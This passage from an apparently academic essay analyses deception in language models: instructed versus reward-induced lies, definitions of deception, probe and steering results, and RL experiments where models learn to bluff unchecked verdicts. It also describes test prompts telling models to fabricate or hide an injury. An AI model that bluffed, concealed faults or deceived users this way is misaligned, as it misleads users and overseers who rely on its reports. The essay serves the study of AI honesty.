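| Prevent the lie from coming back | Selection history | Two, because the causes need different remedies |
| Explain why the model lies | Causal role for how it lies, history for why it came to | One or two, depending on the question |

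Detection requires the least, since a probe can read a signal that plays no part in producing the lie. In Luikham's experiments, probes trained and tested on incentive-prompted deception at the last token of the prompt reached only 53% balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance, but steering worked best with directions taken from the same position. Probes also transferred better from incentive-prompted to instructed deception than the reverse, while steering directions generally transferred better when they came from instructed deception. Luikham tested only one model, but the results show that an engineer building a detector and one steering the model can get different answers about how similar the same lies are.

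Bajwa and Poesio also found that the best direction for detecting deception wasn't the best for steering. Their evidence about suppression is weaker because they tried only to induce deception. Steering shifted the model's yes-or-no judgements about whether a transcript was deceptive, but hardly changed how deceptive its own replies were.

When the goal is to predict the effects of further training, only the weights matter in principle. But nobody can tell from billions of weights how a component will respond, so common descent may be a useful clue. If both gates developed from a component that writes dishonest characters in fiction, training on honest characters might weaken both. This is a guess, and an experiment could easily refute it.

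A shared gate is most misleading when the purpose is prevention. A developer could disable the gate and stop both lies, but if the reward for unrefuted verdicts stayed in place, the next round of training might produce another gate. Removing the order from the system prompt prevents the instructed lie, while preventing the rewarded lie requires a different reward or tests that catch more bugs.

People can mean different things when they ask why a model lies. A user may wonder how a model that registered the bug could report that there was none, and the gate explains this for both models. A developer may wonder why one of them lies when nobody told it to, and that explanation has to include the reward.

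### Can people count as they please?

A company that has to report every deception mechanism it finds might prefer to report one rather than two. If the count depends on the purpose of the classification, it seems the company could pick a purpose that gives the lower count.

A company could choose the purpose of the classification, but not the result. If it says that it is counting mechanisms in order to suppress them, and that there is only one, anyone with access to the models can test the claim by disabling the gate and seeing whether both lies stop. If only one stops, the company is wrong by its own standard.

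This view works only if the purpose is precise enough to specify a test. Suppose a probe catches 95% of the lies a model is instructed to tell and 70% of the lies it was rewarded for telling, with the same rate of false alarms. If the purpose is just "detection", we can't tell whether to count one mechanism or two, because that depends on how many missed lies the engineer can tolerate. Machery and Weiskopf both wanted a category that would be useful in psychology, but they still disagreed because that aim doesn't determine how much the members of a category must have in common.

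"Steering" is just as vague. Bajwa and Poesio also studied sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. At one strength, steering towards sycophancy made the model less likely to judge a transcript sycophantic, but raised the sycophancy of its own replies from about 1 to 9.42 out of 10. The replies also became much less coherent, so this result needs caution. Still, an engineer who wanted to control sycophancy would have to say which of the two effects they meant.

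Researchers should also choose the purpose and the test before they see the results. Otherwise they can try several tests and keep the one that gives the number of mechanisms they wanted.

### Does this end the dispute or move it?

This view can end some disputes. If an engineer who builds lie detectors counts one mechanism for the purpose of detection, and an engineer who repairs reward functions counts two for the purpose of prevention, they may have nothing left to argue about once both have stated their purposes. The view doesn't resolve disagreements between people who share a purpose but disagree about what serves it. If two engineers both want to predict the effects of further training, and only one thinks the models' histories would help, they need an experiment to test whether the histories improve the predictions.

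Boyd's supporters can also say that some divisions are better than others because they serve many purposes. If instructed and rewarded lies had different signals, separate gates, different ancestors and different reasons for being there, every row of the table would give two mechanisms, and there would be little point in calling the division a convention. Craver could accept this, since he says only that convention enters *partly*. Purposes matter most in mixed cases such as the inherited gate, where the rows give different answers.

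In those cases, part of the dispute is about which purpose should take priority. A regulator who orders developers to fix every deception mechanism has to write one rule for everybody. If the rule counts mechanisms for the purpose of suppression, a developer who disables the gate has complied. If it counts them for the purpose of prevention, the developer also has to change the reward, which costs more. The regulator can't derive that choice from a theory of mechanisms, because it depends on which harms the regulator most wants to avoid and who should bear the cost. The regulator would probably do better to require that the lies stop now and not return after the next round of training, instead of counting mechanisms.

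## Whether deception itself is defined by its history

A regulator who wants to stop a model's lies has to define deception, and so does anyone counting deception mechanisms, because a mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon. Two matching circuits might produce different kinds of falsehood, one that the model was instructed to tell and one that became frequent because it was rewarded. If both kinds are deception, the circuits may be the same deception mechanism. If only one is, the circuits might still share a mechanism for false reports, but not one for deception, however well their parts match. Experiments on the circuits can't settle which falsehoods are deception, so the definition has to come first.

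Researchers have defined deception by the deceiver's intent, the deceiver's gain, or the function of the deceptive thing. Only definitions based on function explicitly refer to history.

### Intention

On the traditional definition, you deceive someone if and only if you intentionally cause them to have a false belief. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a fuller version by Ward and colleagues, meant to cover AI systems as well as people. Agent $S$ deceives agent $T$ about a proposition $\phi$ if:

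1. $S$ means to bring about something that $T$ decides or does, and succeeds.
2. $\phi$ is false, but $T$ accepts it as true.
3. $S$ doesn't share that belief.

$S$ doesn't have to tell a lie, since a true statement or a well-chosen omission can have the same effect.

The paper also adapts this definition to algorithms without mentioning intention. An algorithm is deceptive if it causes someone to act as though a false proposition were true, and doesn't itself operate as though it were true. This version is easier to test, but it counts accidents as deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and hides the fact, yet nothing in it picks the false report for its effect on anyone.

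The example is plausible because language models also choose their words partly at random. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, a factual record and asked a yes-or-no question about it. In the cases where random choice could produce the false answer, about a fifth of the answers were false. Some were false even though the model had assigned the true answer a higher probability.

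A better sign of intention is whether the model's answer depends on what the listener knows. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the model plays a trading system that has acted on a secret tip and has to report to a manager, Amy. When the prompt said that Amy didn't know about the tip, the preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The effects were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones. Still, both models responded to whether their answer could mislead, which is at least part of what intending to mislead would involve. The experiment varied only the prompts, so it doesn't show whether falsehoods that training rewarded also depend on what the listener knows.

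### Benefit

Some insects mislead their predators or prey, although they are probably too simple to intend anything. To count this as deception, many researchers define deception by the sender's benefit instead of its intention. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis defend a view of this kind that they take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. On this view, a sender deceives a receiver if and only if the sender's signal misleads the receiver and the sender benefits from misleading the receiver. The benefit condition is meant to rule out accidents, since a process such as natural selection reinforces a signal when misleading the receiver benefits the sender. Skyrms's formal definition also requires that the receiver be worse off, but Fallis and Lewis drop this condition because people tell white lies for the listener's good.

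Skyrms measures how much a signal $m$ tells a receiver about a state of the world $q$ by how far it changes the probability of that state:

$$I(m,q) = \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid m)}{P(q)}$$

Suppose half the programs that users submit are buggy, and a model approves all the sound ones and 60% of the buggy ones. Among approved programs, the share with bugs is $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. When the model approves a buggy program, its approval carries $\log_2(0.375/0.5)$, or about −0.42 bits, of information about the true state. The value is negative because the approval makes the user less inclined to believe the truth, which is that the program has bugs.

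Skyrms also counts a signal as misleading if it raises the probability of any false state. Fallis and Lewis object that this is too broad. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups and you find that one cup is empty. The probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so the probability of a false state has risen, but you have learned something and nobody has misled you. Fallis and Lewis count a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

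Both versions imply, oddly, that a model that approves every program misleads nobody whose expectations match its behavior. Of the programs it approves, 50% have bugs, the same share as among all programs, so its verdict carries no information. Fallis and Lewis accept a similar result for fireflies. *Photuris* females imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that arrive. Once the males' responses reflect how many flashes are fake, a flash indicates only that a female of one species or the other is nearby, which is true. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the imitation is then sneaky but no longer deceptive.

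Someone who has just started using the model doesn't have such well-calibrated expectations. Gregory McWhirter's definition handles this case better, because it compares how one sender uses a signal with how senders in general use it. If only 10% of the programs that reviewers usually call "correct" have bugs, a model that calls every program "correct" is misusing the word. But on this definition there would be no deception if every reviewer became equally careless, and Fallis and Lewis reject it too.

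### Function

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that benefit is the wrong test, because some people will tell a lie that costs them a little and helps someone else a lot. In their definition, a state $M$ is deceptive if and only if:

1. $M$ has the function of causing misinformation, or of keeping someone from acquiring a particular piece of information.
2. $M$ does lead to misinformation.

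"Function" here means an effect that explains why the thing exists, through natural selection or someone's intention. The firefly's flash has its function because selection favoured flashes that fooled males. Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship had its function because he meant people to believe it. A monkey that wrongly thinks it has seen a predator and gives an alarm call also misinforms its companions. That is a mistake rather than deception, since monkeys have alarm calls because the calls were true often enough. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the same idea to people, so that behaviour whose function is to mislead is deceptive even if the person doesn't intend it.

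This view and McWhirter's disagree mainly about whether present facts alone can establish deception. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a sudden mutation that makes part of a population misuse a signal. McWhirter's definition would count this as deception at once, but they think it is more like a collective error, since its effect isn't what made the misuse spread. On their view, a network's first false verdict after a chance update would also be an error, while the same verdict a thousand updates later could be deception. The user would be equally misled both times, so the functional definition is a poor guide to harm, though it helps explain why a falsehood keeps recurring.

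### Two false alarms

Two animals that scare birds with false alarms show how the definitions treat different histories. The walnut sphinx caterpillar whistles when attacked. For *Whistling in caterpillars*, researchers reared these caterpillars from eggs and pinched them with blunt forceps, and 94% whistled. Yellow warblers that attacked the caterpillars hesitated, jumped back or dived away. The response is probably inherited, because *A Comparative Analysis of Sonic Defences in Bombycoidea Caterpillars* reports that in tests on 17 species, 82% of caterpillars made a sound at the first simulated attack. An abstract quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *How and why does this caterpillar whistle?* (2015) describes a later experiment with recordings. Many species of birds dived for cover or froze when they heard two types of the whistle, as they did when they heard the calls birds give when a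 hawk is overhead.

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, seems to learn its deception. Yong (2014), in *The Bird That Cries Wolf Changes Its Lies*, describes how the biologist Tom Flower tracked 64 of them in the Kalahari. Drongos warn other animals of real predators, but sometimes they give a false alarm when a meerkat or a pied babbler has found food, then take the food it drops as it flees. These thefts supply about a quarter of their daily calories. According to *Food theft by deceptive alarm calls in the fork-tailed drongo*, recordings of false alarms were as effective as recordings of true ones at alerting babblers and meerkats.

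Babblers react less each time they hear the same false alarm, but a different call restores their response. Drongos switched calls on three-quarters of their repeated attempts to rob the same animal, and were more likely to switch after a failure. Flower doubts that drongos intend to manipulate other animals' minds, and thinks they mostly repeat whatever got them food before.

Neither animal clearly deceives on the traditional definition, and both do on the benefit definition if their calls mislead. Both can also deceive on the functional definition. The whistle would get its function from natural selection, and the drongo's false alarm would get its function from learning, if learning can create functions, as Garson and Millikan hold. The caterpillar's case is less certain because *Whistling in caterpillars* proposes that the sound merely startles birds. If selection favoured the whistle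 only because it startles them, the whistle doesn't have the function of misinforming.

If the whistle imitates an alarm, both calls are deception despite their different histories. A definition can therefore use history to decide whether something is deception without using it to divide deception into kinds. Someone who accepts the functional definition still needs another argument, such as the selection view of mechanisms, to conclude that instructed and rewarded lies have different mechanisms.

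### Do both code reviews count as deception?

Suppose the user believes the false verdict in both of the original cases.

| Definition | Told to deceive | Rewarded for unrefuted verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to cause a false belief | Yes for the operator, disputed for the model | Not necessarily |
| Misleading signal that benefits the sender | Yes, if the operator is the sender | Only if the reward depended on a false belief |
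| Function of misinforming | Yes, through the operator's purpose | Only if misinforming helped to earn the reward |

Whether a model deceives when it follows an instruction to mislead is disputed, because the aim may belong entirely to the operator. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) accepts that models will deceive when instructed, but Shkolnikov compares such a model to a person reading out somebody else's misleading script. Smith and colleagues suspect that some models are only acting. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt in which a secret service agent has reason to hide a security breach from the President. The model's reply described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a story would, and they doubt that it was trying to fool anybody.

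The code reviewer is harder to excuse because its user wants a real answer and doesn't know about the system prompt, whereas a theatre audience knows that the actors are acting. The wording of the order also matters. A model can obey "call every program correct" without regard to what the user believes, but it can obey "deceive the user about bugs" only by producing a false belief. If we can attribute intentions to models at all, the second order is a good reason to attribute an intention to deceive.

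Benefit is harder to establish, because the model gains nothing obvious from obeying, while the operator keeps a client. We could call the operator the sender and the model only the means of sending, but then the operator is the deceiver.

For the rewarded verdict, the answer depends largely on who or what gave the reward, as it did on the selection view. Skyrms checks for benefit by comparing the sender's payoff with what it would have been if the receiver had known the truth. If automatic tests determine the reward, the model would have scored just as well with a user who knew about the bug, so misleading the user brought no benefit. The verdict had no effect on the tests either, since they would have missed the bug whatever the model said. If a human evaluator determines the reward, an evaluator who knew about the bug would have withheld it, so misleading the evaluator benefits the model.

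Two reward-trained models could therefore have identical weights and differ in whether their past falsehoods count as deception. With automatic tests, a verdict the model was instructed to give would be deception, at least by the operator, while a verdict it was rewarded for giving might not be deception under any of the three definitions. This is a problem for anyone who wants a lie detector, because the user needs a warning in either case.

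### Behavioural and strategic deception

Recent work on language models often avoids the problem by defining deception broadly. *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intention, but it does require benefit, meaning that the false belief must lead to outcomes that serve the system's objectives. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, require neither. They define deception as producing outputs that systematically cause or maintain false beliefs, which covers both code reviewers, and then sort cases by how goal-directed they are.

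Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model might lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It might have seen mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it might have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief would serve. The output is the same in all three cases. They call the first two cases *behavioural deception*, in which misleading outputs are side effects of training, and the third *strategic deception*. Classifying a case as strategic deception requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading the recipient would advance it, and selects the output for that reason.

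The paper treats behavioural and strategic deception as ends of a continuum and predicts that they will look different inside a model. A behaviourally deceptive model may represent the correct answer while giving a false one. A strategically deceptive model should also represent what the recipient believes and how misleading them would help. The paper surveys 50 benchmarks but doesn't test this prediction.

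The distinction mixes history with present structure. "Side effects of training" describes where an output came from, while the conditions for strategic deception describe what the model is doing now, and training could also produce a model that meets those conditions. Some cases are therefore hard to classify, such as "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Shi and colleagues list them as strategic, but Smith and colleagues use them to illustrate their doubt about whether such behaviour is strategic or just a conditioned reflex.

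Smith and colleagues draw a similar line using a classification of animal deception. In conditioned deception, an animal responds to a cue. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without thinking about what its owner will believe. In tactical deception, the deceiver acts to affect another's mind, as a poker player does when bluffing. The original classification also separates innate responses from learned ones, but Smith and colleagues merge them because they see no obvious equivalent of that distinction in the training of a language model. They classify cases by how the deceiver would behave if the target's beliefs were different. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably conditioned.

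Neither distinction matches the one between instructed and rewarded falsehoods. An instructed model might plan its answer around what it estimates the user already suspects, or it might just say "correct" wherever the instruction applies. Reward could likewise produce either kind of model. In the toy graph for false reports, a cue switches on a gate, and no variable represents the user's beliefs. If that graph fully described both models, they would share at most a behavioural mechanism. A first test would be to tell each model, before it answers, that the user has already found the bug. A model that still says "correct" is probably responding to its cue, as the dog does, rather than to what the user believes.

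## Whether training selects for deception

Under the functional definition, a false verdict is deception only if it has the function of misinforming. Under the selection view, whether two gates are one mechanism or two depends partly on their functions. Both positions assume that training can give functions to a network's outputs or parts. Natural selection can give functions because organisms vary, compete and leave descendants. A network in training is only replaced by a slightly altered version of itself, so it isn't obvious that training can do the same.

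### Retention without reproduction

Garson thinks a selection process can give functions to things that never reproduce. In his generalised theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that helped it leave more copies than its rivals in a population, or just outlast them.

His main example is selection among synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, but two weeks later only one still does, because the synapses compete and the winner drives out the others. Synapses also compete in the visual cortex. When researchers covered one eye of newborn kittens, most of the cells there came to respond only to the other eye. Disuse alone can't explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept cells that respond to both. The active connections must have displaced the idle ones, although no synapse copied itself.

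Garson considers the requirement of reproduction arbitrary because the retention of one synapse over another, like natural selection, explains why a trait is there, separates functions from accidents and allows for malfunction.

He applies the same reasoning to trial-and-error learning. If an animal tries several behaviours and gets food for pulling a lever, it pulls the lever more often, and "because that brings food" correctly explains why. Millikan agrees that such learning creates functions, but thinks each pull of the lever is a copy of an earlier one. Garson suspects that the animal just keeps one disposition and loses others. If so, nothing is copied, and on Millikan's theory the behaviour would have at most a derived function. On Garson's theory it has a direct function either way.

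### Do rocks have functions?

Without some restriction, this theory would give functions to too many things. Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones, but nobody thinks hardness has a function in rocks. Garson replies that scattered rocks are not a population, since one rock's survival has no effect on another's. Neander then asked him about rocks in a pile, where the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson responded by adopting a measure called linkage, the share of all possible pairs whose members affect each other's chances of survival. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, which gives a linkage of 0.4. Synapses competing for a single muscle fibre have a linkage close to 1.

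Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, points out that a pile of three rocks can have a linkage of 1. He also doubts that the measure picks out the right population of neurons, because a neuron survives only if its owner does and so is also competing with its owner's rivals. He thinks retention explains less than reproduction, since it can explain why an individual lasted, with nearly all its properties, but not why one of those properties spread. Roloff therefore treats functions based on retention as borderline cases at best. He prefers to say that the brain has an inherited mechanism for strengthening connections that led to success, and that a strengthened neuron derives its function from that mechanism.

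I think Roloff is right that linkage doesn't exclude every pile of rocks, but this matters less for neural networks because the training algorithm specifies which things compete.

### Rival answers and rival parts

Bottman and Oblomkov use a training method that scores each of eight answers to a prompt against the group's average, so a higher reward for one answer lowers the scores of the other seven. All 28 pairs of answers affect each other, so the linkage is 1. They also cite Rad and colleagues, who model this kind of training as a replicator process, which biologists use to describe competing variants.

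The reproduction requirement is also easier to meet here than it is for synapses. On Millikan's account, as Roloff explains it, B is a copy of A if B resembles A because of how A was, and would have been different if A had been different. When a sampled "correct" receives an above-average reward, the update makes that answer more probable, so later verdicts resemble it partly because it succeeded. Because the connection is only statistical, a strict reader could deny that this is copying. Garson's theory would still apply, because the model has retained one disposition over another.

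This argument is about verdicts and is harder to make for a gate. Bottman and Oblomkov's fine-tuned models give the verdict at the start of the answer, so all eight answers to a prompt share the activations that lead up to it, including those of any gate. The verdicts differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. The answers therefore include no rival versions of the gate for training to select among. Training instead strengthens the gate because a stronger gate would make the higher-reward verdict more probable.

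Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, draws a distinction between neural selection and neural construction that applies here. In selection, synapses compete to survive, while in construction the brain builds and strengthens connections as it uses them. Under Hebb's rule, for example, a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps to activate another, whether or not any other connection weakens. Garson denies that construction by itself creates new functions. If it did, practically every connection that grows with use would have one, and a theory of function that included construction would be almost uninformative about the brain.

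By that standard, a false verdict could have a selected function even if the gate behind it had none. Under Roloff's alternative, the gate could still derive a function from developers' use of the algorithm to strengthen whatever leads to reward. Components inside the network may also compete. Once one component makes a verdict nearly certain, all eight answers agree and the update from that prompt disappears, so a slower component is not strengthened further. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by disabling the first component early in training and checking whether a second one takes over.

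Pretraining is less like selection. Each update makes the next word in the text more probable. The possible words compete, since their probabilities must add up to one, but the text determines which word gains, regardless of any effects of the model's own output. Garson describes a similar contrast in immunology. "Instructionist" theories held that a foreign substance moulded antibodies to its shape, whereas the selectionist theory holds that the body makes many different antibodies at random and multiplies those that fit. Pretraining is closer to instruction, as is fine-tuning on example answers. A component that learned to produce falsehoods from either kind of training would therefore have no selected function on Garson's theory, at least until a later reward favoured what it did.

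Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the idea of selection more broadly. They describe training as a form of artificial selection and say that a weight configuration's function depends on its role in minimising the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. On this view, the results of pretraining would have functions too. But if reducing a quantity step by step is enough for selection, then a ball rolling downhill also undergoes selection. This loose notion of function may be enough for their theory of what a model's internal states represent, but it is too loose for deciding whether training favoured a gate *because* it hid bugs.

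In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) finds it implausible that large language models are sources of mental intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. But he uses Millikan's theory of language to argue that their outputs are meaningful because they depend on a language that already exists. By similar reasoning, the word "correct" in a model's output might have a function that comes from the word's history in English, whatever training did to the network.

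### When a bluff pays more than an attempt

Garson's theory specifies what selection would have to be like, but we need experiments to find out what a given reward selects. In Bottman and Oblomkov's code task, the verdict "correct" always gets a reward $b$, because the reward function can't check it. The verdict "buggy" gets $r$ only if the model also gives an input on which the program fails. On a buggy program, "correct" is a *bluff* and "buggy" with an input is an *attempt*. The success rate $p$ is the share of attempts that pass the check.

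Most of the runs use logic puzzles instead of code, because their answers can be checked exactly. If p1 and p2 are given as facts, p3 follows from them together, and p4 follows from p3, then p4 is derivable. If the last rule instead makes p4 depend on p6, which nothing supports, then p4 is underivable. The puzzles in the experiment have 20 such statements. Answering "derivable" gets a reward of 1 with a valid proof and $b$ without one. Answering "underivable" gets $r$ with a correct list of everything that does follow, and nothing otherwise. The experiment deliberately rewards unproved claims so that "derivable" can serve the same role as "correct". In a third task, on school mathematics, the unchecked answer is "I don't know".

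Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ answers to an underivable puzzle are bluffs. A bluff earns $b$ and an attempt earns $pr$ on average, so the group's expected average is $(kb + (n-k)pr)/n$. Subtracting it from each payoff gives

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b).$$

The update therefore favours bluffs in every mixed group if $b$ is greater than $pr$, and attempts if $pr$ is greater than $b$. The simplest prediction is that honesty persists when $pr/b$ is above 1.

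For one of the models, $p$ was 0.77 before reinforcement learning. With $b = 0.6$ and $r = 0.737$, an attempt is worth about 0.57 and $pr/b$ is 0.95. In a group with two bluffs and six attempts, a bluff scores about 0.023 above the average and an attempt about 0.008 below it. These differences are small, but training repeats them over many puzzles and steps.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven conditions (four with logic puzzles, two with code and one with mathematics). For logic puzzles and code, they measured honesty as how often the model gave the honest verdict when the unchecked verdict was wrong. For mathematics, they used the share of problems the model answered. They counted a run as collapsed if honesty ended at 20% or less. No run with $pr/b$ above 1 collapsed, and every run at 0.80 or below did. The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and were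 trained for at most 200 steps. Every code run used a single seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, so the thresholds for code are rough.

### The pull of correct answers

The simple comparison leaves out the puzzles on which "derivable" is true. Updates on those puzzles push the model towards "derivable" on the underivable puzzles too. A group also has to contain both verdicts to produce any push. If $h$ is the probability that the model answers "underivable" on a puzzle, the push is proportional to $h(1-h)$, which is 1/4 when the two verdicts are equally likely and 0 when the model always gives the same verdict.

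Adding up the groups, and treating all pairs of puzzles of the same kind alike, Bottman and Oblomkov find that the expected push towards honesty on underivable puzzles is proportional to

$$W_t(\tilde{p}\,r - b) - s\,W_o\,c.$$

$W_t$ is the total of $h(1-h)$ over underivable puzzles, and $W_o$ is the total over derivable ones. $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate with each underivable puzzle weighted by $h(1-h)$, so that puzzles on which the verdict never varies don't count. $c$ is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on derivable puzzles. Finally, $s$ compares how far an update on a derivable puzzle moves the verdict on an underivable one with how far an update on another underivable puzzle does. The push is positive, and honesty rises, when

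$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{s\,W_o\,c}{W_t\,b}.$$

For the model with $p = 0.77$, measurements before training gave $s = 1.03$ and $W_o/W_t = 1.57$, with $c$ close to 1. With $b = 0.6$, $\kappa$ is about 2.7, so honesty would rise from the first step only if $\tilde{p}\,r/b$ were above about 3.7. The weighted rate $\tilde{p}$ is 0.78, so $\tilde{p}\,r/b$ is only 0.96. But $\kappa$ soon shrinks, because the model quickly settles on the right verdict for derivable puzzles and the groups for those puzzles stop contributing to the updates. This explains why runs just above the simple threshold dipped before they recovered. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose again to between 94% and 98%.

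### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *for* a property from selection *of* the things that have it. If a sieve lets only small beads through, and all the small beads are green, the sieve performs selection for smallness and selection of green beads. Roloff adds that selection for a trait requires the trait to cause the success generally, not just in single cases.

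Bottman and Oblomkov don't use this distinction, so applying it to their results is an interpretation. With $W_t$ set to 1, the expected push in the running example is $(0.575 - 0.6) - 1.62$, or about −1.64. Roughly 98% of the initial push towards bluffing therefore comes from puzzles on which "derivable" is the right answer. At this stage training selects for correct verdicts, and bluffs increase mostly as a by-product, because the same change in the network affects both kinds of puzzle. Once $\kappa$ has faded, any remaining push towards bluffing comes from the bluffs' own advantage over attempts, and training then selects for bluffing.

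One code run supports this reading. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model at a ratio of 1.25 on buggy programs alone, which removes $\kappa$. After ten steps, it labeled 92% of held-out buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% when training also included correct programs. But by step 30, it also labeled every correct program buggy. Raising the reward for attempts had a similar side effect. At a ratio of 3, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training, although a false report of a bug was never rewarded.

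A critic could say that this divides the trait too finely. If the trait is "answering *derivable*", training favours it because of the reward it brings across all the puzzles, and a bluff is one more instance of it. If the trait is "answering *derivable* when that is false", most of its early growth is a by-product. The first description fits better at the start of training, when $s$ is near 1, meaning that an update moves the verdict on both kinds of puzzle almost equally. The second fits better later, when models that stay honest give different verdicts on the two kinds.

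Even training that selects for bluffing does not select for misleading anyone, because the reward is $b$ regardless of what anyone believes. These experiments therefore produce false verdicts but not yet deception by the functional definition.

### A checker and a lottery

Bottman and Oblomkov also compared two reward schemes with the same expected reward at the start. The *checker* gives a reward of $r$ for an attempt only if it is valid. The *lottery* gives $r$ at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate. The lottery rewarded 77.2% of valid attempts and 77.3% of invalid ones, so its rewards did not depend on validity.

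At $pr/b = 0.95$, they trained four seeds under each reward for 160 steps. Under the checker, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Under the lottery, honesty fell to 1% or less in all four seeds. The recoveries under the checker were unsteady. One seed was only 42% honest 20 steps before it reached its final 83%.

This happens because practice improves the attempts if the reward depends on their quality. With these rewards, an attempt earns more on average than a bluff once its success rate passes $b/r$, about 0.81. Under the checker, the rate rose from 0.77 to between 0.86 and 0.87, which brought the current ratio to 1.06 or 1.07 before attempts disappeared. Choosing easier puzzles can also raise the success rate, but it accounted for only about 1 point of a 12-point rise measured on the training puzzles. Under the lottery, the success rate stayed near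 its original value while attempts were common.

This is a cleaner test of selection for a trait than biologists can usually run. The checker and lottery rewards favoured honest verdicts equally at the start, but the validity of an attempt caused its success only under the checker, and validity improved only there. On Garson's theory, the capacity to write valid refutations could get a function from the checker but not from the lottery.

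The checker can rescue only runs that start close to the threshold. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two checked seeds ended honest, and at 0.80 none did. On puzzles with longer proofs, before their runs at 0.92 had finished, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction that each of three checked seeds had a 4% to 13% chance of ending at least 60% honest. The three seeds ended between 20% and 47% honest, while the three lottery seeds ended at 0.2% or less.

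### Paying generously first

These results suggest that developers can safely use a lower reward for attempts if they first train the model under the checker with a high one, then reduce it once the model's *current* success rate, $p_t$, satisfies $p_t r/b > 1$. The first phase improves the attempts and lets $\kappa$ shrink.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model from the running example for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, and its success rate rose to 0.87. They then cut the reward to the level that had given the original model a ratio of 0.95, and honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for another 100 steps. Bluffs reappeared after the cut and peaked at about 8% of the answers to underivable puzzles, but became rarer again because attempts now earned more reward. When the first 100 steps used the lottery instead, the success rate didn't rise, and after the cut honesty dropped to 29% before it recovered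 to 83%.

On the longer proofs, they first trained a model with rewards only for valid proofs and refutations, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. Three seeds trained from that model at the lower reward stayed at least 67% honest throughout, while the three seeds trained at that reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. This is encouraging, but only one model per set of puzzles had gone through a phase of generous rewards under the checker.

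### Is the truth withheld or shifted?

A model that calls an underivable puzzle derivable might have lost the ability to distinguish the two kinds. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the model's activations from before reinforcement learning and applied it, unchanged, to ten collapsed models. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random derivable puzzle higher than a random underivable one, was between 0.92 and 0.99 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). The collapsed models had therefore not lost the distinction, since their activations still encoded it.

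However, the scores of underivable puzzles were higher in the collapsed models. They averaged between +2 and +13, compared with −18 to −9 in runs that ended honest. Derivable puzzles in the collapsed models averaged between +22 and +27. The probe's original cutoff was 0, with positive scores meaning "derivable", so it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, much as the models themselves did.

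Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models still represent the truth but no longer report it, so they call the behaviour bluffing. In the toy graph, this would be a gate that stops $T$, what the model represents as true, from affecting the answer. But the rival design, in which training shifts the truth score, fits the moved scores at least as well. If the shift that raised a buggy program's score from −2 to +1 also raised a sound program's from +2 to +5, a probe would still separate the two perfectly, even though the model now represented both as correct.

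A third possibility is that a probe fitted before reinforcement learning learned to read a mixture of the truth and the verdict the model was about to give. This model was about 99% honest then, so the two were the same on nearly every puzzle. Training would then have changed the part of the mixture that tracks the coming verdict and left a trace of the truth.

Steering would help separate these explanations. If researchers pushed an underivable puzzle's score back below the cutoff and the model still answered "derivable", that would favour a gate that ignores $T$. If the model switched to "underivable", either of the other two explanations could be right. Bottman and Oblomkov read the activations but did not change them.

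## Whether instructed and uninstructed deception work the same way inside models

In the puzzle about the two code reviewers, we stipulate that their parts do the same work, but this might be false of real models. The most direct evidence comes from Luikham, who compared orders and incentives by reading and changing the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

### Orders and incentives in one network

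In one of the instructed prompts, the model operates a fleet of delivery vehicles. It is told that a vehicle needed remote help to finish a delivery, and is instructed to answer deceptively, using fabrication. The user asks whether the vehicle finished on its own. In one of the incentive prompts, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a faulty guard has led to an injury. Reporting this will bring heavy fines and an order to stop work. The user asks about the guard, and the model has no instruction to lie.

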